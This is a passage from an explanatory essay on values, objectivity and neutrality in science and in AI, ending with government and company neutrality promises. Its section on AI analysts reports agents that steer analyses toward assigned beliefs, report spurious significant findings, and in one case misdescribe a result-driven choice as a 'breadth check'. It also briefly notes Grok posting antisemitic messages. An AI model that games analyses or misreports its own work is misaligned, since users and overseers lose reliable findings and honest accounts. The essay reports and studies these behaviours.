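| Douglas's rule about roles | Forbids it | Permits it |
| Disclosure | Forbids only the secrecy | Permits it if the scientist admits it |
| Democratic endorsement | Permits it if the public favours equality | Forbids it unless the public shares the prejudice |
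| Rawls's test of values | Permits it, since the value is fair | Forbids it |
| Shared conventions | Forbids it | Forbids it unless the field's own standards are that lax |

Relying on conventions works best here, partly because both scientists break ordinary rules. It would work less well for the Ambien trials, whose researchers seem to have followed the conventions of the time. Most proposals need to be combined with another, and Cabrera himself says that having the right values may not be enough. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"* (2022) reviews fifty years of environmental and health policy and questions whether any single test would work, because scientific advice has so many settings and audiences.

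### The case for keeping values out

Defenders of the value-free ideal can cite this difficulty as a reason to keep values out. If scientists may adjust their standards to suit the stakes, a scientist who wants a certain result can usually find stakes that justify it, and may do so in good faith. The Stanford entry raises the question of how to prevent such abuse, and suggests that the value-free ideal might serve as a first approximation until we have a general theory of which values are harmful.

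Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga make a similar argument in *Sisyphean Science* (2023). They grant for the sake of argument that value-free science is unattainable, and even that attaining it would be undesirable. They still think scientists should act as if science ought to be value-free, because a goal can be worth pursuing even if nobody should reach it. In practice, scientists would look for points in a study where people with different values would draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and try to remove those points by collecting stronger evidence or hedging the conclusion.

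Brown replies that Menon and Stegenga allow exceptions on moral and practical grounds, so scientists need value judgments to decide when the rule applies. He is right, but a rule with exceptions can still be useful. Speed limits, for example, slow drivers down even though drivers have to judge what counts as an emergency.

Hugh Lacey's defence, as Brown describes it, concerns the established knowledge found in textbooks. Lacey thinks a claim belongs there only after research has removed all legitimate doubt, which may take decades. By then no inductive risk remains that would call for value judgements. Brown complains that this is little help to a government that needs advice this year. Lacey agrees that many decisions to act on a claim involve values. He and Douglas may therefore disagree less than it seems, because he is mostly describing textbook knowledge while she is mostly describing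 reports to regulators.

The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois defended the value-free ideal on democratic grounds. According to *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright, 2017), he thought that society should support science because it can guide social reform, but that scientists at work should aim only at the truth. In 1898 he was planning research on the lives of black Americans. He expected Southerners, black and white, to suspect that any such study served a political scheme, such as deporting black people to Africa. People who suspect this will not support the research or act on its findings. So scientists who want their work to improve society should not let that wish affect what they report.

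Du Bois held his own side to the same standard. He attacked historians who had distorted the period after the Civil War to keep the peace between North and South. He sympathised with the black historians who answered them, but said their work suffered from partisanship too.

Du Bois thought that if scientists weighed the consequences privately while pretending not to, the truth would come out and destroy the public's trust. Bright finds a better argument against doing this in Du Bois's defence of democracy, which was that many well-informed people decide better than a few. Du Bois supported votes for women, for instance, because no man knows what women want as well as women do. A scientist who adjusts a conclusion because of its likely effects is interpreting the evidence through one person's experience, when reporting the conclusion unadjusted would let everyone else interpret the evidence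 too.

The argument from trust depends on how the public reacts to scientists with political aims, and Bright says that Du Bois did not adequately support his claim about that reaction. The argument for spreading the decision more widely doesn't rely on that claim. It works well when scientists can hand over an unadjusted result, but less well in the rat liver case, where the pathologists had to make judgments before there were any numbers to report.

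Du Bois later had regrets, writing that he had faced situations that demanded action before any detailed study was possible, like a builder who must put up a bridge before testing the materials. Bright takes him to mean that one may sometimes accept a hypothesis on less evidence than usual because waiting would do too much harm. If so, Du Bois had come to accept a form of inductive risk in which the stakes reduce the evidence required.

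The worry about democracy remains even if the value-free ideal fails. In a democracy, officials get their authority from voters and experts get theirs from knowledge, and the ideal is meant to keep the two from conflicting. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) calls the ideal self-defeating in this role. In risk assessment, scientists and policymakers have kept up an appearance of value-freedom by pretending that all thought about consequences can be left to the political side. Brown holds that any replacement for the ideal must address the worry about democracy. If scientists use values, citizens need some assurance that those values can legitimately influence policy.

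### One answer about a painkiller

The accounts can disagree about a single chatbot answer. Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks whether a new painkiller is safe. In the only large trial, there were 24 heart attacks among the 4,000 people who took the drug and 16 among the 4,000 who took a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot gives these figures and this caveat, then suggests asking a doctor about other painkillers first, because a heart attack is much worse than knee pain.

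The answer passes Douglas's test because a value affects how much evidence the chatbot requires before it calls the drug safe, without changing or replacing any of that evidence.

The AI's advice may still fail Longino's standard of objectivity. If the advice follows from a rule about caution that a few employees wrote and the company keeps private, pharmacists who think the rule is too cautious have nowhere to challenge it and no reason to expect a response. Rewording the advice would not help, because the problem is how the company made the rule.

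On Koskinen's account, whether a chatbot's answer about a drug trial is objective depends on which risks matter. The chatbot's developer may have trained it not to tell people what they hope to hear, which reduces one risk. But if the drug's manufacturer ran the trial and nobody has checked its work, the manufacturer's bias is still a risk. Anyone who thinks that risk is important shouldn't call the answer objective, even if the chatbot has copied every number correctly.

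Now suppose the company publishes its rules, invites patients and pharmacists to criticise them, and makes changes in response. The critics persuade it that frightened patients stop taking drugs they need, so it tells the chatbot to stop mentioning the heart attacks. The company now does much better by Longino's norms, at least until another critic objects. But the new answer fails Douglas's test, because the chatbot withholds evidence to keep people calm.

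## What studies of scientists at work show

Most of the arguments so far concern what scientists ought to do with their values, but historians, sociologists and experimenters have studied what scientists do in practice. A history of scientific pictures can show how the meaning of "objective" changed, but measuring how much today's researchers differ when given the same data requires an experiment.

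### Three ideals in scientific atlases

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison studied atlases, the books of pictures that show anatomists, botanists and others what the things they study look like. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) describes three ideals that atlas makers followed. The earliest, from the eighteenth century, was *truth to nature*, which meant showing the typical form behind many imperfect specimens. For his famous 1747 engravings of the human skeleton, the Leiden anatomist Bernhard Siegfried Albinus picked a well-proportioned skeleton, had his artist copy it precisely, and then corrected its flaws. He considered this legitimate because knowing which features were accidents was part of an anatomist's skill.

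As the ideal of mechanical objectivity spread in the nineteenth century, scientists came to see that sort of correction as a vice. The British physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops from what he glimpsed in a flash of light, and his drawings were symmetrical. When he photographed splashes in the 1890s, they were lopsided. He had seen irregular splashes before but had treated them as exceptions. Scientists who shared his alarm at this wanted machines to make the pictures, and preferred a blemished photograph to an improved drawing.

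In the twentieth century, some atlas makers decided that machines alone were not enough. Frederic and Erna Gibbs filled their 1941 atlas of brain waves with machine-drawn traces, but they thought practised readers could diagnose epilepsy from them better than a formula could, and they wrote the atlas to train such readers. Daston and Galison call this ideal *trained judgment*. The earlier ideals remained in use, and many bird guides still have paintings of a typical bird instead of photographs of a real one.

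Scientists have therefore not always taken "objective" to mean "free of personal judgment". This doesn't show that the three ideals are equally good, since Worthington corrected a real mistake about splashes by photographing them. The ideals also guard against different mistakes. Albinus wanted to avoid mistaking an unusual specimen for a typical one, while Worthington had learned not to trust what he expected to see.

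AI that reads medical scans mixes two of these ideals. It runs automatically, as a camera does. But if its developers trained it on scans that radiologists labelled, it reproduces the radiologists' trained judgment, including any mistakes they share.

### Why officials under suspicion turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that outside pressure often leads people to rely on numbers even when an expert's judgment might serve them better. Experts under suspicion need rules they can point to, because they lack the trust that would let them use their discretion.

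His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and levees. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's projects, and it responded by making its cost-benefit calculations increasingly uniform. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept more room for judgment. In 1853, British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed rule could replace their discretion in deciding whether an insurance company was sound.

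Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", which is much of the appeal of saying "the computer decided". An official who refuses someone a benefit because of a computer's score is harder to accuse of favouritism than one who refuses it on a hunch. This protection can be justified, because a rule that applies to everyone does limit favouritism. But somebody chose the rule, and the official may know no more about that choice than the person who was refused.

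The Corps's opponents could at least redo its calculations. A person who loses a benefit because of a language model's assessment may be unable to do the same, since the model's training did not produce a list of rules. An official who appeals to the model gets the same protection, but critics have much less to check.

Porter compares only a few professions, which differed in many ways besides how much people trusted them. His cases make it plausible that distrust leads professions to rely on numbers, but they can't show how often this happens, and they don't show that the numbers were wrong.

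### What the moon scientists said about detachment

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that the scientific community follows a set of norms, one of which he called *disinterestedness*. He thought that scientists have the same range of motives as other people, but that it is in their interest to act as if they cared only about the truth, because rivals will check their results.

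Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who were studying moon rocks from the Apollo missions. He returned to them several times over about three and a half years, as new rocks arrived, and published the results in 1974. The scientists thought the picture of an emotionally detached researcher was naive. The three whom colleagues most often named as attached to their own hypotheses were also among those they rated most highly. Mitroff concluded that science also has counter-norms, including emotional commitment to one's own ideas. Without that commitment, a scientist might give up a good idea at the first bad result.

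Mitroff's study is good evidence that leading researchers are not detached. It is much weaker evidence against Merton's norm, which depends on rivals checking one another and not on how they feel. Mitroff also relied on what elite scientists said about themselves and one another, and fame may itself bring a reputation for stubbornness. Scientists' attachment to their own theories about the moon is also not a political value.

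Harry Collins, another sociologist, looked at how such disputes end. In the 1970s physicists disagreed about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves. Collins argued that you have to know whether a detector gives the right result to know whether it works, but you need a working detector to know the right result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that physicists escaped this circle with the help of social considerations such as their careers and their community's interests. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that they escaped it with ordinary scientific checks, such as calibrating the apparatus and ruling out sources of error.

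Both men may be partly right. Collins can show that no fixed procedure forced the physicists to agree. But a physicist who abandons a doubtful result may be both protecting a career and responding to a failed calibration, and the two are hard to separate in a case study.

### What machine-learning papers praise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, draws on published papers rather than interviews, which depend on what people will admit to. The researchers read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went line by line and noted each quality that the writers presented as a merit of their work.

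According to Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the team analysed more than 3,500 sentences, and two people independently read 40% of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. For example, if two readers agree on 80% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. So the readers mostly saw the same values in the same papers, but the results still depended a fair amount on who was reading.

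*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* identified 59 values in the papers it analysed. The most common included performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance appeared in 87% of the papers in the 2021 version of the analysis. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible harms.

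Some of these values are close to Kuhn's epistemic ones, since a model that generalises well makes accurate predictions about new cases. Efficiency is harder to classify. Birhane and colleagues argue that the field often defines its values in ways that favour large organisations, for example by treating efficiency as the ability to handle ever larger datasets. This is an interpretation, and the counts alone are not enough to support it.

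The counts show what influential authors thought would impress readers, but not what they cared about or that any result was wrong. All the papers predate 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss their work's broader impact, so silence about harm was partly a convention. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to extend this kind of analysis, but leaves the question of whether stated values vary with funding to later work.

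### Twenty-nine teams and the red cards

None of this evidence shows how much a result depends on who did the analysis. An experimenter can measure that by giving many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered about 2,000 players in four European countries. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not.

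The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players. Teams differed in which other factors they adjusted for, such as a player's position, and in how they accounted for the same referee appearing many times.

The twenty-to-nine split overstates the disagreement. Suppose two teams both estimate a ratio of 1.3, but one calculates a 95% interval of 1.05 to 1.61 and the other 0.98 to 1.72. Only the first result is significant, because only its interval excludes 1, yet the teams nearly agree. No team found a significant bias in the other direction.

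### Seventy-three teams and the welfare state

Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke ran a larger experiment and published it with the participants in 2022. They gave 73 teams data from an international survey and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then designed its own analysis.

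The teams produced 1,253 statistical models. In about 58% of them the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while about 25% showed a clear negative effect and 17% a clear positive one. The organisers coded more than a hundred of the teams' decisions, but taken one at a time, these explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the differences in the teams' conclusions.

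This spread is a measured example of the gap between evidence and conclusion. It proves that the teams had discretion, as the pathologists who counted tumours in the dioxin study did, but not that politics guided them. Two sociologists with identical politics might disagree about whether to measure immigration as a *stock* (the share of a country's residents born abroad) or as a *flow* (the number of people who arrive each year minus the number who leave). Neither choice is biased, but a country with many settled immigrants and few new arrivals scores high on the first measure and low on the second.

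### Whether the teams' politics predicted their results

The organisers had also asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The first analysis found that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the results, but Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the data from 71 of the teams in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and disagreed.

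Their main objection was that the first analysis compared teams with different politics while adjusting for the type of model each team used. If politics affects the results *through* the choice of model, that adjustment removes the effect the analysis was meant to detect. It is like asking whether rich people get to work faster, but comparing only people who travel the same way.

The table gives their results on a standardised scale. Positive numbers mean that immigration is associated with more support for social policies. The adjusted figures account for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. Other participants had scored each team's design without seeing its results.

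| Teams | Number of teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average score from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

After adjustment, the estimates from pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.085 (standard error 0.031), equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. Combinations of five design choices, including whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow and which countries to include, accounted for 68% of the difference. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that produced the most negative estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that produced the most positive.

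Borjas and Breznau acknowledge weaknesses in their study. Only nine teams were anti-immigration. Nobody assigned the researchers their politics, so something else might explain both a team's politics and its methods. Borjas and Breznau also can't say whether anyone steered towards a conclusion on purpose. A team might have stopped looking once it found a result that made sense to it.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, make a more damaging criticism. The plain averages differ by just 0.033, and the gap reaches 0.085 only after adjustment. Through what they call a coding error, the adjustment for discipline put some teams in a category of their own. A regression fits such a team perfectly whatever it found, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of politics. They argue that this effectively excluded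 80 estimates from four teams, and that those estimates contradicted the hypothesis. With the teams back in, the effect was no longer significant.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that their conclusions need no correction.

Each side supports its case by running many models. Borjas and Breznau reported an effect of politics, at the lenient 10% level, in 88% of 883 models. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The two groups disagree about whether researchers' choices produced the result, and their own findings depend on which models they chose to run.

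If four of the 71 teams can make the difference, the study is weak evidence that politics shaped the estimates. So few teams opposed immigration that it is also weak evidence that politics had no effect. A commenter on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare, so it isn't obvious which result a biased supporter of immigration would want.

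### The same experiments with AI analysts

Since early 2026, several groups have repeated these experiments with AI agents, language models that can write and run code. Agents are cheap to run, log every step, and can start again with no memory of their last attempt. Most importantly, experimenters can assign an agent a belief, which they can't do with a human researcher.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran four language models nearly 5,000 times on three questions, including the one about red cards. The answers varied widely, and on a question about television news and political views some agents found a positive effect and others a negative one. Vague questions could not explain the differences, because the researchers told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. Some agents in pilot runs recalled the published football result instead of analysing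 the data.

Telling the agents to look for support made a large difference, while telling them that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest one. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the question, from the most sceptical instructions to those that most encouraged finding support. These figures include only runs that another AI model had approved as methodologically valid.

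Agents can also disagree without any such instructions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same records of share trading. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it growing by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrinking by 4.6%. Both can be true if share prices are rising. When asked about market efficiency, 87% of the agents running one Claude model chose one kind of measure, and all of those running another chose a different one. A user who chooses a model because it is cheaper may therefore also get a different measure.

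Written criticism from other AI agents hardly reduced the spread. Showing the agents the most highly rated papers reduced it sharply, because the agents copied those papers. Such agreement is little evidence of objectivity, since the agents would have copied a bad choice just as readily.

### Giving an agent a political view

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 the immigration data and a short statement of belief, for or against immigration. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. The human figure is disputed, so the comparison needs care, but the effect on the agents does not depend on that figure.

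According to the logs, each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two groups got nearly the same results in the first round but diverged later. When early models showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took it as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and tried something else. Pro-immigration agents came to use immigration flows more often, which tended to give positive results, and immigrant stocks less often, which tended to give negative ones. At the end, both groups favoured models that suited their assigned belief.

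An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports across four research questions, and in a sample of 40 reports, 78% passed with most of the human experts on their panel. Bias may therefore be hard to detect by reading the final paper, because a reader sees only one reasonable analysis and not the 99 others.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result from the same survey. They ran two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies changed some of their methods but hardly affected their average estimates.

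Then the researchers told the agents to select results that fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. It did this mostly by not setting a rule in advance for what would count as support. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. A critic who compared only the estimates would have missed almost all of the change in Claude Code.

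The two studies' findings may differ because Miao's agents had to choose one result out of a hundred, but the model also matters. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated Miao's experiment with the original model and two later ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

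These experiments changed only the instructions, so unlike the human studies, they can establish cause. They show that a stated belief can skew a model's analysis without any obvious error, but they can't show that human beliefs do the same. A finding about one model also may not hold for its successor a few months later.

### A preference for significant results

The newer agents ignored their assigned politics, but they still did not judge the evidence neutrally. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". A valid test chosen in advance would produce a significant result about 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

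Searching is enough to explain much of this. The simulated data had nine outcomes, each measured twice, which makes 18 possible tests. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would come out significant by luck is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60.

The outcomes were related, which lowers the figure, but agents could also try different subgroups and adjustments, which raises it. An agent that reports the best of these results can mislead its reader even if all its calculations are correct.

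Wanting a striking finding is a non-epistemic value, because whether a result would impress a team has no bearing on whether it is true. Human researchers under pressure to publish know this desire well. It isn't political, so an audit that looked only for left- or right-wing bias would miss it in these agents.

The agents' own accounts of their conduct were also unreliable. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna analyse the immigration data for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank. It tried six outcomes, described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", and then reported the one with the clearest negative effect, even though the think tank would be unlikely to want that result.

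To find out whether the results had driven that choice, the researchers ran the agent again on 1,000 random subsets of the countries. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 subsets where it gave a result at least as significant as the original, and in 32 of the 500 where it did not. The researchers used this difference to correct the original p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant. On the simulated trials, the same method cut GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to about 5%.

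## What neutrality claims about AI promise, and whether the arguments defeat them

Most official promises of AI neutrality concern political parties and ideologies, so an agent that hunts for statistically significant results could keep such a promise and still mislead its user. Whether the philosophers' arguments refute a promise of neutrality also depends on what the promise covers.

### Rules for the US government's suppliers

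President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Under the order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking*: models must answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and admit uncertainty when good information is missing or conflicts.
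- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asked for them or can easily find out about them.

That last exception is hard to reconcile with the demand for neutral tools, because disclosing a model's slant does not remove it. Trump told his budget office to let companies comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions. So part of the neutrality principle is a disclosure rule, like the one some philosophers propose for scientists.

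The budget director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", and it relies mostly on paperwork. Agencies must ask every vendor for its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its known risks, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask how the model's instructions deal with questions "subject to individual interpretation", what its filters block, and how the model performed on the vendor's own bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget director extends it.

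The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, then had to turn the principles into contract language. Companies objected to its June 2026 draft. One trade group argued that contractors who only run or resell another company's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the duty limited to commercially reasonable efforts, and wanted agencies to use widely available tests instead of their own undisclosed ones.

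The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of a formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It is much milder than the earlier version, requiring contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model's output prioritizes accuracy and objectivity and indicates uncertainty. It drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, as Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must still supply documents about those principles if an agency asks.

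However, the government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A contractor could therefore comply fully with the clause and still lose the work because an official thinks an answer is ideological.

The order still binds agencies despite GSA's retreat. On 20 October, a day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded buyers in a memo that compliance with the principles is mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes the Pentagon's templates for requesting documents and writing contracts, which each part of the department can adapt to the risks of a purchase. A company that sells one model to several agencies may now have to agree to several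 versions of the same promise.

### What companies promise, and a Chinese contrast

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, the company said one of its aims was to avoid "steering users with an agenda". The February version also barred businesses that build on its models from passing the AI off as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. In October 2025 OpenAI went further and announced that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The news story *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objected that the company had never defined "bias".

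The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is unsure.

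OpenAI's most specific promise about objectivity is narrower. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company pledged never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor and found no change to the "red line" principles, which include this pledge. Objectivity is also a default for OpenAI's models that users can override only with an explicit instruction, such as a request for a one-sided campaign speech.

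OpenAI does not claim that any of this is value-free. In the same article, it describes deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" as "inherently value-laden decision-making", and adds that a model cannot determine which trade-offs to make through intelligence alone. The company still promises objectivity, although it accepts much of what critics of the value-free ideal argue.

In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to be even-handed, so that people across the political spectrum regard it as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and keep its own opinions to itself, much as a professional who deals with the public would. It should also prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most views on request, and stay accurate on sensitive subjects.

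xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, puts truth ahead of balance. Its founder, Elon Musk, has called the goal a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. In July 2025 the company's published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Later that month, users found that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering a contested question. xAI then told it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. The episode shows how little a promise to seek the truth settles if nobody specifies which sources to trust.

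Chinese regulators require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", not to be neutral. Their interim measures, in force since August 2023, also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, and require providers to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate. A provider cannot fully meet both the political and the accuracy requirements when someone asks about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Under Vought's guidance, US agencies may ask vendors whether they have changed a model to comply with another country's rules, and a Chinese company would have to answer yes.

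### Neutrality of aim, treatment and effect

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its high street to cars, and residents ask a chatbot about it. Calling the chatbot neutral could mean at least three things:

- *Neutrality of aim*: the company does not intend to favour either side.
- *Neutrality of treatment*: the chatbot applies the same rules to both sides and gives them answers of the same quality.
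- *Neutrality of effect*: the chatbot leaves neither side better or worse off.

A company with no stake in the town has a neutral aim. But if its model learned mostly from newspapers that oppose traffic schemes, it may write a better leaflet for the opponents than for the supporters, and then its treatment of the two sides is not neutral. If it writes equally good leaflets for both sides but only the opponents think to ask, the effect still favours the opponents.

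The political philosopher John Rawls wrote that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", that is, any particular overall view of how to live and what is right. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes this phrase, which describes neutrality of aim. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable, because even a just constitution will lead some ways of life to gain followers and others to lose them.

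The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". He was not defending the idea that governments should be neutral about how people live, which he criticised, but his remark is useful for judging how evenly a chatbot treats opposing sides. A chatbot that writes 300 words for one side and 280 for the other is not perfectly neutral, but it comes much closer than one that writes 300 words for one side and refuses to help the other.

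The table sorts the promises by the sense they fit best.

| Promise | Closest sense |
|---|---|
| The US order's truth-seeking principle | Accuracy alone |
| The US order's ban on encoding partisan judgments | Aim, with an exception for disclosure |
| Vought's guidance on bias tests that compare prompts in pairs | Treatment |
| GSA's "reasonable efforts" | Accuracy alone |
| GSA's tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Unclear, because officials decide what is ideological |
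| OpenAI's pledge about system messages | Aim |
| OpenAI's goal of no political bias "in any direction" | Unclear, and could be any of the three |
| Anthropic's constitution | Treatment, with a separate duty of accuracy |
| xAI's truth-seeking | Accuracy alone |
| China's interim measures | None, since they require stated political values |

The Pentagon's templates carry the order's two principles, so they belong with the first two rows.

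The order's phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools" is vague, but it cannot sensibly mean neutrality of effect, the one of the three senses that conflicts with the order's demand for truthful answers. A developer cannot provide both when the evidence favours one side. If there is good evidence that closing the street would reduce asthma attacks, a chatbot that reports it will help the supporters. To avoid helping either side, it would have to hide or blur the finding.

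### "Ideological dogmas such as DEI"

The most obvious objection to the order is that it is partisan. Trump forbade ideological dogmas in general but named only DEI, which his opponents tend to support. Deciding that DEI is a dogma and that nothing on the right deserves a mention is a political judgment.

Part of the order's definition of DEI concerns factual accuracy and equal treatment. It includes, for example, distorting information about race or sex. But it also covers "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, and researchers can investigate some claims about both, for example by sending employers identical job applications under different names and counting the replies. If an agency rejected a model for reporting the results accurately, because the definition names the topic, it would be treating a value as a reason to ignore evidence. Douglas's rule and the value-free ideal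 both forbid this, and the order's own truth-seeking principle seems to as well.

People who defend the order can answer that it bans dogma rather than research, and they can point to the three cases that Trump gave as reasons for it. They are quite different from each other:

- An AI system changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures. This was inaccurate, whatever anyone thinks of DEI.
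- Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. This was unequal treatment.
- A third claimed that nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This was a moral judgment, and Trump objected to it because of a different moral judgment, that preventing mass death matters more.

The first two cases are good evidence that complaints about "woke AI" are not purely partisan, since a Democrat and a Republican can agree that Vikings were mostly not black. The third case shows that Trump's standard for an unbiased answer includes a value. Almost everyone shares this value, so a model that reflected it would hardly be partisan.

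Defenders can also say that the government is only acting as a customer. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what private companies sell to the public. Customers may reasonably be choosy, but the US government is a large customer, and a company may not want to maintain one model for federal agencies and another for everyone else.

Vought's omission of "such as DEI" makes the wording of his version more even-handed, since the rule now covers dogmas of the right as clearly as those of the left. But his version does not specify who decides what counts as a dogma, and GSA's clause has the same gap. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will for *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that testing models for bias is reasonable, but that "ideological" content could mean very different things to different people. She worried that the phrase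 might let officials reject a company after deciding that some topic is ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the milder wording still leaves officials some room to pressure a company, though less than the earlier drafts did.

### From "some values enter" to "one side is favoured"

Many people who say that AI cannot be neutral rely on an argument like this:

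1. To build a language model, people have to choose which texts to include, which answers to reward and how sure the model should be before it asserts something.
2. Evidence does not settle all of these choices, so some of them depend on non-epistemic values.
3. A system that depends on such values favours the people who hold them.
4. A system that favours some people over others is not neutral.
5. So no language model is neutral.

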